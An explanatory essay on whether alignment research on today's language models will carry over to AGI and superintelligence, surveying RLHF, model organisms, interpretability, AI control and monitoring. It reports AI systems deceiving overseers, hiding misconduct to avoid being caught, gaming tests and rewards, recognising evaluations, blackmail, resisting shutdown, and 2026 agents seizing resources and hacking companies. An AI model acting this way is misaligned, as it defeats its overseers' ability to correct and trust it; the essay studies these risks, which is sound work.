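# Should alignment research target today's language models or future kinds of AI?

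## What is the disagreement, and who takes which side?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Most people in the field now study large language models (LLMs), AIs that first learn to predict huge amounts of human-made data, chiefly text, and then go through further training. ChatGPT and Claude are LLMs, and so are the agents that now write software for hours on their own. But many researchers joined the field because of the danger from AI that does not exist yet: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be far better than people at nearly all of it. Researchers disagree about how much the research on today's LLMs will help align AGI and ASI.

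### How developers make an LLM, and what alignment researchers do with it

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes the stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model processes from 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web, books and code, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a "base model", which does little except continue text. Given the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Lambert's example of a base model supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about who governed Florida.

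Developers next train the model on written examples of requests with good answers, so that it answers instead of rambling. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. It estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's score and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Developers then train the LLM to raise its score minus a penalty, which grows as its answers drift from those it gave before RLHF. Without the penalty, the LLM can over-optimise the score, which is only a stand-in for what people want.

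Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that bases the reward on whether the final answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of LLM training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lambert thinks the base model limits what an LLM can do and later training helps it reach that limit, though he leaves open whether RL at a large enough scale teaches new abilities.

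Alignment researchers work on the finished model or on a version that they have altered. Some run behavioural tests, which look only at what the model does. Petri, a tool from Claude's developer, Anthropic, uses one AI to invent situations and play the user, and another to score the transcripts for deception and other bad conduct. Others build model organisms, which are models they train to have a flaw so that they can study it. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained an LLM to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams who did not know about this objective to find it, and three succeeded. Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found representations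 of emotions inside Claude, and "loving" was among the most dominant.

### Two gaps between today's models and dangerous ones

Researchers who doubt that results from today's language models will hold for future AI may expect developers to build that AI differently, with another learning algorithm or another source of training signal (a design gap). Or they may expect developers to build it in much the same way, but think it will be capable enough to act on bad goals and get away with it (a capability gap). *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* is mostly about the design gap. It argues that nobody would study the hand-written bots of a 2000s shooter game and expect to learn what algorithms run inside an LLM. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* is about the capability gap. It argues that making a current product behave well is a separate problem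 from aligning superintelligence, which any plan must eventually solve.

A finding about today's language models can hold for AI with a different design but fail for AI that is much more capable. One example is the finding that people who review an AI's actions can catch the harmful ones. It would probably hold for an AI built on entirely new principles that is about as capable as a good engineer, because reviewers could still read the code it writes and check the payments it makes. It would not hold for an LLM trained exactly as LLMs are today but much more capable than any reviewer. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to fail eventually, when humans "cannot recognize malicious behavior even if pointed out to them".

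People confuse the two gaps partly because the same property can create either one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, gives his reasons for expecting a new kind of AI to be more dangerous than LLMs. He grants that a pessimist about LLMs might give the same reasons for fearing more powerful LLMs.

### How different could the successor be?

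A successor that is "not an LLM" could differ from today's language models slightly or greatly, and how much of today's research would still apply depends on how much it differs. The changes below are ordered roughly from smallest to largest, judged by how much of the system's ability would still come from a network that learned by imitating people. A real system could combine several of them.

1. LLMs with continual learning, meaning lasting learning during use. Today's LLMs mostly stop changing when training ends. A successor might keep adding to a store of memories, or keep adjusting its own weights (the numbers that training sets). Work on this is under way: a commenter under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* points to Doc-to-LoRA, a method for "instant LLM updates" that the company Sakana published in February 2026. Almost everything about the model stays familiar, but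 a test before release describes a system that will since have changed.

2. LLMs trained mostly by RL. How close current models are to this depends on what one measures. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, cites a guess that RLVR takes 20% of training compute and allows that the share could be over 50%. Yet he calculates that even at 50% it might supply only 0.01% of the information that the model takes in, because a long attempt at a problem yields little more than a pass or a fail. A commenter objected that a model's goals and general reasoning habits might take very little information to specify, so that a small share could matter a great deal. Byrnes agreed with most of that.

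3. Hybrids with symbolic systems, where much of the ability comes from an explicit program, such as a search procedure or a body of rules, joined to a neural network. Tools for reading networks would cover only part of such a system. David Krueger, one of the researchers whom FAR AI (2024) interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, expected something broader still, in which networks like today's sit among many components that nobody has invented yet.

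4. Agents that learn from reward without imitating people. Byrnes's "brain-like AGI" belongs here: it would use the human brain's main learning methods and get its goals from RL. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that started with no human games to copy and worked its way up to superhuman chess and Go. It would still learn from people in the way that a child does. If Alice said something it did not understand, it would ask her what she meant, where pretraining teaches an LLM to reproduce what people say in that context.

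Only the last is plainly a new paradigm, with a different learning algorithm and a different source of training signal. Even that distinction may be less clear in practice. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that developers can mix imitation with RL in basically every paradigm, and would do so to get useful results sooner. If that is right, the first version of a brain-like AI might already be attached to an LLM.

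### The case for working on current methods, and the dissenters

The argument for studying existing methods is older than today's LLMs. In 2016 Christiano, who would soon help to develop RLHF, wrote an essay on what he called prosaic AI alignment. He thought developers might conceivably reach AGI by training large neural networks with some variant of RL, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which he thought was high enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that people could start on the problem immediately, since the proposals of the time hardly depended on the details still to come. The work would matter most if AGI came soon, and the sooner AGI came, the more likely it was to come from known methods. He also expected whatever people did build to share many techniques with the prosaic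 version, so the work would keep some value even if the guess about design was wrong.

Christiano, who gave prosaic alignment its name, doesn't fit neatly on either side. Ten years after the essay, in *Returning to ARC*, he judges that it describes 2026 well, and he suspects that the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI will be no larger than those of the past decade. He is much more worried about gains in capability than about changes in design, and guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI. As a backup in case those methods fail, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he now runs, is looking for a way to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does.

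Anthropic argued for working on real models in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*. It said that some safety methods only work on large models and that some of the most serious problems may only appear in systems near human level, so researchers need such systems to work on. The company's researchers do not take good behaviour in current models as proof that alignment is solved. Evan Hubinger, for example, calls most current LLMs "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

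Redwood Research, a nonprofit, has a different reason for studying today's models. In 2024 its researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris argued that developers should have safeguards that hold even if a model deliberately works against them, an approach they call AI control. They aim it at the first AIs useful enough to transform research and the economy, and do not expect it to hold against vastly superhuman ones. Greenblatt told FAR AI that those first AIs might be "qualitatively much dumber than humans" in some ways and still automate large amounts of work. If so, the models researchers can test now are a reasonable guide to those first AIs.

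Others dissent from all this in two rather different ways. Byrnes believes that LLMs will never scale to ASI and that a brain-like AI probably will, perhaps in 5 to 25 years. He expects that AI to have a much stronger tendency to scheme and deceive. He is glad that some people plan for dangerous LLMs, but thinks brain-like AI is more likely to cause catastrophe and more neglected.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned of superintelligence for two decades, argues that methods that work while people can still correct an AI may fail once it outthinks them. *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's summary of its views, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. MIRI mainly tries to gain more time to work on alignment. It has "a very small alignment research team", according to its spokesman Rob Bensinger, who is quoted in the discussion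 under a 2026 forum post, *PSA*.

### How many people are on each side?

There is no census of the field. Three rough counts exist, and they measure different things.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think of LLMs as being on a smooth, continuous path to ASI. His estimate is based on people's working assumptions. Many of them, he says, will agree if asked that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as if they won't. His evidence is informal. He puts "pretty much everyone" at several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, in this group. He also scrolled past 20 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, before he found one that neither concerned today's LLMs nor assumed that they would scale to ASI. If 95% of posts did one or the other, a run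 of 20 would come up about one time in three, but it would still come up about one time in twenty if the share were 86%. The posts also came from a single site, where a few busy authors can fill a page. It seems safe to say that a large majority think this way, but the 95% figure is Byrnes's impression.

FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* reports older and more divided views. It draws on interviews with 17 AI safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Asked what the first human-level AI would look like, seven said roughly that it would resemble the LLMs of that time, with some changes to the training and added software to let it act. Four leaned towards something quite different. The other six aren't counted on either side because not every topic came up in every interview. The sample was not representative, and nobody from MIRI was available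 to take part.

Among the four doubters, Adam Gleave pointed out that training data might run out first. Daniel Filan recalled that people once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about.

Seven to four is far from 95%, but both figures can be right because FAR AI asked for a forecast, and researchers' forecasts need not determine what they work on. Two of the seven thought the field should concentrate on LLMs however likely LLMs were to lead to human-level AI, since nobody can study a system from a paradigm that does not exist. They compared LLMs to a truck coming towards you, which you have to deal with even if heart disease is more likely to kill you.

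The 2026 dispute was about capability. *PSA* claimed that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence. It listed ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. It excluded most work on evaluations, control, policy and the study of misalignment as indirect, but said it was not calling that work a mistake. Its writers later conceded that the original title had been "unnecessarily provocative" and that they were not sure where to draw the line.

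Christiano replied that probably a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, on how training generalises, on interpretability, and on provoking bad behaviour to study it. He thought much of this was likely to stay useful as AI gets more powerful, even if it does not scale indefinitely. Another commenter proposed calling most of the work at Redwood and Anthropic "meta-alignment", meaning work that should help somebody solve the problem later but is not itself a plan for solving it. A third commenter thought people were using "alignment" for two targets: methods that would work at any level of capability, and methods that need to work only on the earliest superintelligences, which could then help align their successors. The second target might be much easier, and people who have it in mind will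 count far more of today's research as progress.

None of this shows how many people are preparing for an AI of a different design. ARC is first on the short list of those working on superintelligence, and it plans to apply its methods to LLMs. Much of that list could fall within Byrnes's 95%.

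## Why might results on today's models stop applying?

Byrnes thinks Claude's good behaviour is mostly sincere. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he agrees with most alignment researchers that it would be strange to suspect today's LLMs of secretly plotting while they behave well, though he was more confident of this before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became common. But he thinks the reason for trusting them won't apply to brain-like AGI and may stop applying to LLMs.

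### Imitation brings decency with it, and reward may not

An AI does not do something difficult by chance, so Byrnes asks where the ability came from. For an LLM, his answer is "99%" that a person would have written much the same thing in similar circumstances. Pretraining makes the model write as people do without needing a motive to copy them. People who write kindly don't usually turn on each other when circumstances change, so a model that copies their kindness mostly copies that consistency too.

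Byrnes says nothing like this happens in a brain. People copy others when they want to: they may take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and avoid it if someone they despise does. He traces those wants to reward. Suppose Ahmed is queueing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn what Ahmed wants and what queueing gets him, but would want to join the queue only if they already liked ice cream. A brain-like AGI would learn about people this way, and could understand them as a hunter understands an animal, without caring what happens to them.

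A brain-like AGI's goals would have to come from a reward function, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that produces real concern for people. Older RL systems often found loopholes in their reward functions, and one program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Developers could train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its score as the reward, much as RLHF does, but Byrnes thinks this works in RLHF only because the RL is kept weak, so the LLM stays close to what pretraining made it. A brain-like AGI would need strong RL to become competent. If its reward depended on how its behaviour looked, it could score as well by learning "don't get caught doing bad things" as by learning "don't do bad things", and Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid getting caught.

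With continual learning, an AI might pass a test with good intentions, then spend months working out new ideas and options, and end up with different intentions. Byrnes grants that continual learning would also help if the reward function is right, because the function would correct the AI soon after each mistake. He therefore worries less than LLM researchers do about how training generalises to new situations. But a correction comes too late if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere or rewritten its own reward function.

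On Byrnes's account, people also learn from reward, yet most of them care about others. He infers that evolution built compassion into the brain's reward function, using the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what those lines are. So he thinks the right reward function can produce decency, but programmers are unlikely to find it by luck. His view is plausible for an AI that starts without any imitation of people.

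It is less clear whether findings on today's models would stop applying to an AI built on top of an LLM. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that LLMs can reach superintelligence only if developers make them rely on pursuing outcomes instead of imitating people, which would remove what makes them safe. A commenter objected that such an AI might keep human-like goals because it started from human imitation. Byrnes replied by imagining millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humanity has made, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to choose by what gets results, and that the influence of pretraining would fade over the centuries. The commenter answered that humans also choose ideas by results, but their social instincts keep them from becoming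 ruthless. Even if Byrnes is right about the sealed world, an AI could do much useful or dangerous work long before the influence of pretraining had faded.

In June 2026 Byrnes wrote that he finds the literature on LLM alignment and control "mostly not applicable" to his worldview, and skims it just enough to know what he is missing. He was talking about the non-LLM designs he works on. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, Ryan Greenblatt replied that he thinks many current methods would transfer even to the kind of AI Byrnes has in mind.

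### How much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation?

Byrnes supports his "99%" with an example he calls "somewhat-made-up". In it, a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof, and he guesses the chance of a correct answer at each stage of training. The gain at each stage can be measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance.

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
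|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After RLHF | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156.1 of the 164.4 bits, or 95%. The difference between that and 99% hardly matters, since Byrnes made the numbers up. A more serious problem is that the percentage depends on the proof's length. An untrained model picks tokens more or less at random, so if it has 100,000 to choose from, its chance of producing a particular string of ten tokens is 10⁻⁵⁰. For a string of 50 tokens the chance is 10⁻²⁵⁰, and starting from that figure would raise pretraining's share to 99%. But many of the extra bits would account for producing readable text instead of gibberish, so we can learn little from them about where the skill at mathematics came from.

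More RLVR would barely change pretraining's share of the bits in this example. Going from a 30% chance of success to certainty adds only 1.7 bits, so the share can't fall below 94%. RLVR could matter much more on problems that a model has almost no chance of solving after pretraining. Suppose that chance were 10⁻²⁰, and RL raised it to 30% by starting with easier problems and moving to harder ones. Later training would then supply 39% of the bits. An AI that goes well beyond what people have written would face problems like this, and Byrnes says that if RLVR scales up enough, people should worry more about LLMs deceiving them.

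A few bits could also matter a lot for safety. In the example, RLHF and RLVR together supply only 8.2 bits but make a correct proof 300 times as likely. If training favoured a deceptive habit by the same factor, a habit that had appeared in 0.1% of answers would appear in 30%.

A finding about LLMs that mostly imitate might not hold for LLMs shaped more by RL, even without a new paradigm. In Byrnes's account, pretraining leaves a model with a lot of good behaviour that stays good, a little that would turn treacherous given the chance, and some that is grumpy or incoherent. RLHF removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour, but it can't remove the treacherous behaviour, which looks just like the good behaviour until the chance comes. RLVR then strengthens whatever succeeds, and he expects this to favour treachery. Part of his evidence is that heavy users reported more lying and cheating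 from reasoning models than from earlier LLMs. He thinks better training tasks would reduce the effect but doesn't know whether they could eliminate it.

### The sharp left turn and the first try

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to work far outside the situations it met in training but its alignment does not. He expects training to push AIs towards general competence because they can learn the same lessons about accurate reasoning from many different tasks. He sees nothing that pushes their goals as strongly towards what people want. A capable AI with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being shut down.

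His main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and a sex drive, which generally helped them do so. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI's abilities improve sharply, and it starts resisting shutdown and deceiving its operators. In a follow-up post, Soares argues that tools for reading the AI's thoughts could fail at the same moment, just as someone who had decoded the brains of every mammal up to the apes would still struggle to decode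 a human thinking about topology.

Alignment methods may have to work on the first try even if AI improves without a sudden jump. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares compares testing an AI to making Bob the mock dictator of a town before giving him the country. Bob's good behavior while the townspeople can still beat him up is poor evidence of what he will do with an army. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, treat this as the central difficulty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers can test their methods only on AI too weak to take over, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough.

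In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the sharp line between before and after. The three have a stake in this because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can find and fix problems. The book responds to the idea of slow progress by comparing AIs to enslaved dragons, whose owner gains little if they grow up slowly because they will kill him once they are mature.

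The disagreement depends largely on whether an AI with bad goals would reveal them while it was still weak. If it hid them until it could win, it would appear safe in every earlier test. But AIs probably won't become perfect at hiding all at once, so developers should get some warnings. If they respond by training against the visible misconduct, though, they could teach the model to conceal it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is already hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

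The evolution analogy is weaker than the argument about the first try. Barnett and colleagues note that natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think a better comparison is a child raised where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest, who will very probably come to agree. Even Byrnes thinks the evolution analogy includes an unnecessary step, since programmers will write an AI's reward function themselves. Soares partly answers the criticism in a follow-up post, arguing that an AI might gain many of its new abilities outside training, as humans gained technology through culture and not through their genes. This point is stronger for AIs that keep learning on their own than for those that learn mainly in training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*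 (2025), Byrnes also sets out the opposite claim, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. He traces part of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes the AI will have, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

### Does good behaviour today count as evidence?

Thane Ruthenis gives the strongest version of the claim that findings about today's models don't carry over to AGI. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023), he accepts that LLMs don't plot against people, but takes this as a sign that they lack the general intelligence of humans, who do plot. In his view, the same properties make LLMs safe and limit what they can do, so developers who remove the limits will also remove the safety. He worries that someone will correctly conclude that LLMs are safe, make what looks like a small change to the design, and never check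 whether the conclusion still holds.

Ruthenis also predicted that developers could scale up the training methods of the time 1,000-fold without the models growing "agency". This has turned out to be a poor guide to LLMs in general. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI from May 2026, worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and hacked other companies in July. Ruthenis could fairly reply that developers had changed the training by adding much more RL. But in that case researchers who study current agents are no longer studying the harmless systems he had in mind, and we should be able to learn more about AGI from their results than he allowed.

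A reviewer of Ruthenis's post thought he had overstated his case, since a system that predicts agents' decisions might become an agent itself. The reviewer still found little comfort in the good behaviour of the AIs of the time, because none of them had to pursue a complex goal in situations that developers couldn't simulate well, with enough power for a single mistake to be catastrophic. Theories that predict disaster under those conditions also predict roughly the good behaviour that people saw when those conditions were absent.

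Ruthenis compared people who are reassured by friendly LLMs to a tribe that adopts a puppy from a nearby city, finds it loyal, and concludes that the city means no harm. Another commenter answered that LLMs, unlike puppies, can do useful and impressive intellectual work, yet remain easy to steer and show no hidden goals. The commenter treated this as evidence of about 1.5 or 2 to 1 that AI could greatly speed up science without becoming dangerous, which would raise a 20% estimate to 27% or 33%. A small update seems right, as long as people also update the other way when agents misbehave, as agents did in 2026.

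Barnett and colleagues complain that MIRI's argument has almost no experimental support. They found that the main chapter on misalignment in MIRI's book relied on a fictional conversation between aliens and stories about an invented company. The book's online appendix lists real cases, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, but they regard these as human vices rather than signs of alien goals. They also say a theory that predicts nothing about weaker AIs can't be tested.

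Soares had partly conceded this in 2022. He wrote that his model had the "inconvenient property" that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he didn't say which levels, so nobody can check. This is a good reason to distrust MIRI's near-certainty, but it doesn't show that today's methods will work on much stronger AI, which nobody has tested either. The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. Agents that seek resources nobody meant them to have are closer to what MIRI feared than a rude chatbot is. But the companies discovered the behaviour, and Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed RL training to improve safety, which is the kind of correction that Barnett and colleagues expect.

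### The problems that researchers have not met yet

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, takes a position between these. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the hard problems. One hard problem is supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. At the time, people could still read a record of what a model had done and judge it themselves. Another is making sure a model behaves well for the right reasons. Models had already failed at this, but they wrote out their bad reasoning openly and fell for invented scenarios designed to expose them.

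Hubinger lists three ways in which models could become badly misaligned, with the chances that he gave each in early 2024 of being a catastrophic problem:

- Pretraining alone might produce a misaligned model. He gave this 5–10% and has since lowered it to 1–5%.
- RL might bring out a bad character from among the many that a pretrained model can play. He gave this 10–15%. So far these have resembled villains from fiction, who are easy to spot. As models improve, RL may favour their best guess at how a real superintelligence would behave, which could be much better at hiding.
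- RL on long tasks in the real world might create an agent with lasting goals of its own. He gave this 20–25% and still considers it the most worrying. Training an AI to run a company for years would reward it for gaining money and influence. An agent with its own goals would then have reason to behave well in training so as to protect them, and training that looks only at results would not correct it.

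The last of these is close to Byrnes's argument, although Hubinger expects it to happen to LLMs. In 2025 Hubinger thought developers had done little training of this kind, and he wanted to build model organisms of the problem before it appeared in practice. If he is right, findings about today's models will become less reliable as their work gets harder to check and their training tasks get longer. The agents that went after resources in 2026 suggest that this has begun.

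AI companies already rely on results from one model to judge the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think that the company's current ones have no severe hidden misalignment. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's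 own account.

If the reviewers are right, the low risk from current models is weak evidence about the risk from the next ones, because developers are working hard to remove the limits that keep it low. Some of those limits may already be disappearing. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

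## Which methods and findings could carry over?

If developers replace LLMs with another kind of AI, they will inherit tools from today's alignment researchers, such as Petri; experimental designs, such as the contest to find a model's hidden objective; and findings, such as the fact that three of the four teams in that contest found it. A tool can work well on an AI for which the old findings are false, so it matters whether people mean tools, designs or findings when they say that research carries over.

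### What the research assumes about the AI

Research is more likely to carry over if it assumes little about how the AI works. The table gives a rough judgement of how likely four common kinds of research are to carry over to a new AI about as capable as today's models.

| Research | What the AI must have | Does the tool carry over? | Does the design? | Do the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Only if new tests confirm them |
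| Model organisms | A way to train it | Partly, since researchers can reuse tasks and data | Yes | Only if it generalises as LLMs do |
| Interpretability | Internal representations like an LLM's | Partly, after rebuilding | Mostly | Unclear |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning written in words | Not without such reasoning | Partly | Mostly not |

Developers could run behavioural tests on almost any successor to today's language models from the first day. AI control requires nearly as few assumptions about how a system works, since people can log and block the actions of any program. But a test may no longer predict behaviour even if developers can still run it. A questionnaire that reliably identifies LLMs that flatter users might be useless on an AI that learned to deal with people in some other way.

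A method can stop working even between one LLM and the next. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model had realised when Anthropic was testing it, so the score was not good evidence that the company had solved the problem. Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied this awareness, and their work helped to show that the tests had stopped working.

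Experiments with model organisms need an AI that people can train to have a chosen flaw. Researchers could train a new AI to exploit weaknesses in its own reward, then repeat the contest to find its hidden objective. They already worry that a flaw they put into an LLM may differ from one that arises by itself, and that problem could get worse or better with a new AI. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 2* expects developers to build dangerous abilities on top of LLMs piece by piece, which would give researchers "intermediate model organisms" with most of what a superintelligence has. The commenter still fears the last step, when someone puts all the pieces together for the first time.

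Interpretability relies on more assumptions about an AI's design. Many of its methods break a model's activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once, and then work out what each part responds to. This may work on other designs too, because any AI with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for a given task. Some researchers also think that AIs that learn about the same world will represent it in similar ways. If so, people might be able to translate a new AI's internal activity into concepts already found in LLMs.

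Reading a model's written reasoning is the method most closely tied to LLMs. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that it fails if the AI doesn't use natural language. But the method is already getting weaker on LLMs. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason his team at Anthropic is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

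### A method that survived the last change of paradigm

Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about how much would carry over between LLMs and an AI like MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules or any human games to imitate. By playing, it learned a model of what its moves would lead to, and it used that model to search for good moves. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that brain-like AGI would be more like MuZero than like LLMs with respect to safety, though not exactly like either.

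Greenblatt agrees that MuZero and LLMs can be very different from an alignment perspective. But both are forms of machine learning, and he thinks RLHF, interpretability and control would transfer between them without much trouble.

The history of RLHF partly supports his view. Researchers developed it on game-playing agents and simulated robots before anyone used it on an LLM. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour was better. A reward model learned to predict the choices using the same formula that developers now use for LLMs, σ(r_A − r_B), except that r was the total reward over a clip rather than the score of an answer. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward function.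 By 2019 OpenAI's researchers were using the method on the language model GPT-2, and in 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained using RLHF.

The design of RLHF carried over from one paradigm to another within a few years, though developers had to add a penalty that keeps an LLM close to its earlier behaviour. A robot starting from random movements had no use for that penalty. RLHF is also a single success picked out with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how much of the other safety research of 2017 proved useful for LLMs.

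Byrnes thinks the difference between RLHF and the reward in a brain-like AGI matters more than the resemblance. He describes RLHF as "a gentle thumb on the scale", which makes an LLM favour some of the behaviour it already has. In a brain-like AGI, the reward would have to build all of the behaviour from scratch. He imagines an LLM researcher objecting that nothing terrible happens when RLHF is too strong, because the model just becomes less capable and starts printing "bean bean bean". Byrnes answers that this is only because today's RL algorithms are poor, and that an algorithm strong enough to produce AGI would, given a badly chosen reward, produce a capable agent with strange goals.

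The 2017 experiments complicate both positions. The agents started untrained and human preferences shaped their whole behaviour, so the method doesn't strictly depend on pretraining. But people could judge a backflip by watching it, and when they couldn't see properly, training went wrong in the way Byrnes expects. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Developers of a brain-like AGI could probably use some version of RLHF, but its record gives little reason to think that it would make the AGI safe.

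Greenblatt also expects that if something like MuZero does lead to AGI, developers will get there gradually, probably by using LLMs as components. That could soften the disagreement, because much of today's research would then apply to part of the system, though it might not apply to the whole. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* gives the example of a spying campaign in which attackers broke their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and had Claude carry them out without seeing their combined purpose. An AI of another kind could direct well-behaved LLMs in the same way.

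### Do interpretability tools work on other architectures?

Almost all LLMs are transformers, a type of network that can look back at every earlier token as it produces the next one. A recurrent network instead carries forward a fixed-size summary, which it updates as it reads. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three methods designed for transformers on two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV.

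The first was steering, in which researchers find the average difference between a model's internal activity on examples that show a behaviour and its activity on examples that don't, then add that difference while the model runs. Paulo and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, including flattery and a wish to survive. The largest change in the probability of any behaviour was 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The probability of flattery hardly changed in either model.

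The researchers also tried the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer of a network to show which next word the model would predict at that point. In the recurrent models, as in transformers, the predictions got steadily better from layer to layer.

The remaining experiment is closest to what alignment researchers want from interpretability. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads internal activity, to pick out correct answers on easy Alice questions, and tested whether it could still do so on hard Bob questions, which the models had been trained to answer wrongly. One of the better kinds of probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer across eleven tasks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

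The results on individual tasks are more informative than the averages. The probe mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks in both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, it scored 0.98 on Mamba and 0.97 on the transformer. On squaring numbers, it scored 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. There were exceptions, such as science questions (0.91 and 0.67). This is some evidence that the two designs represent the same things in similar ways. It also means that a tool that carries over to a new design can still fail on the same tasks.

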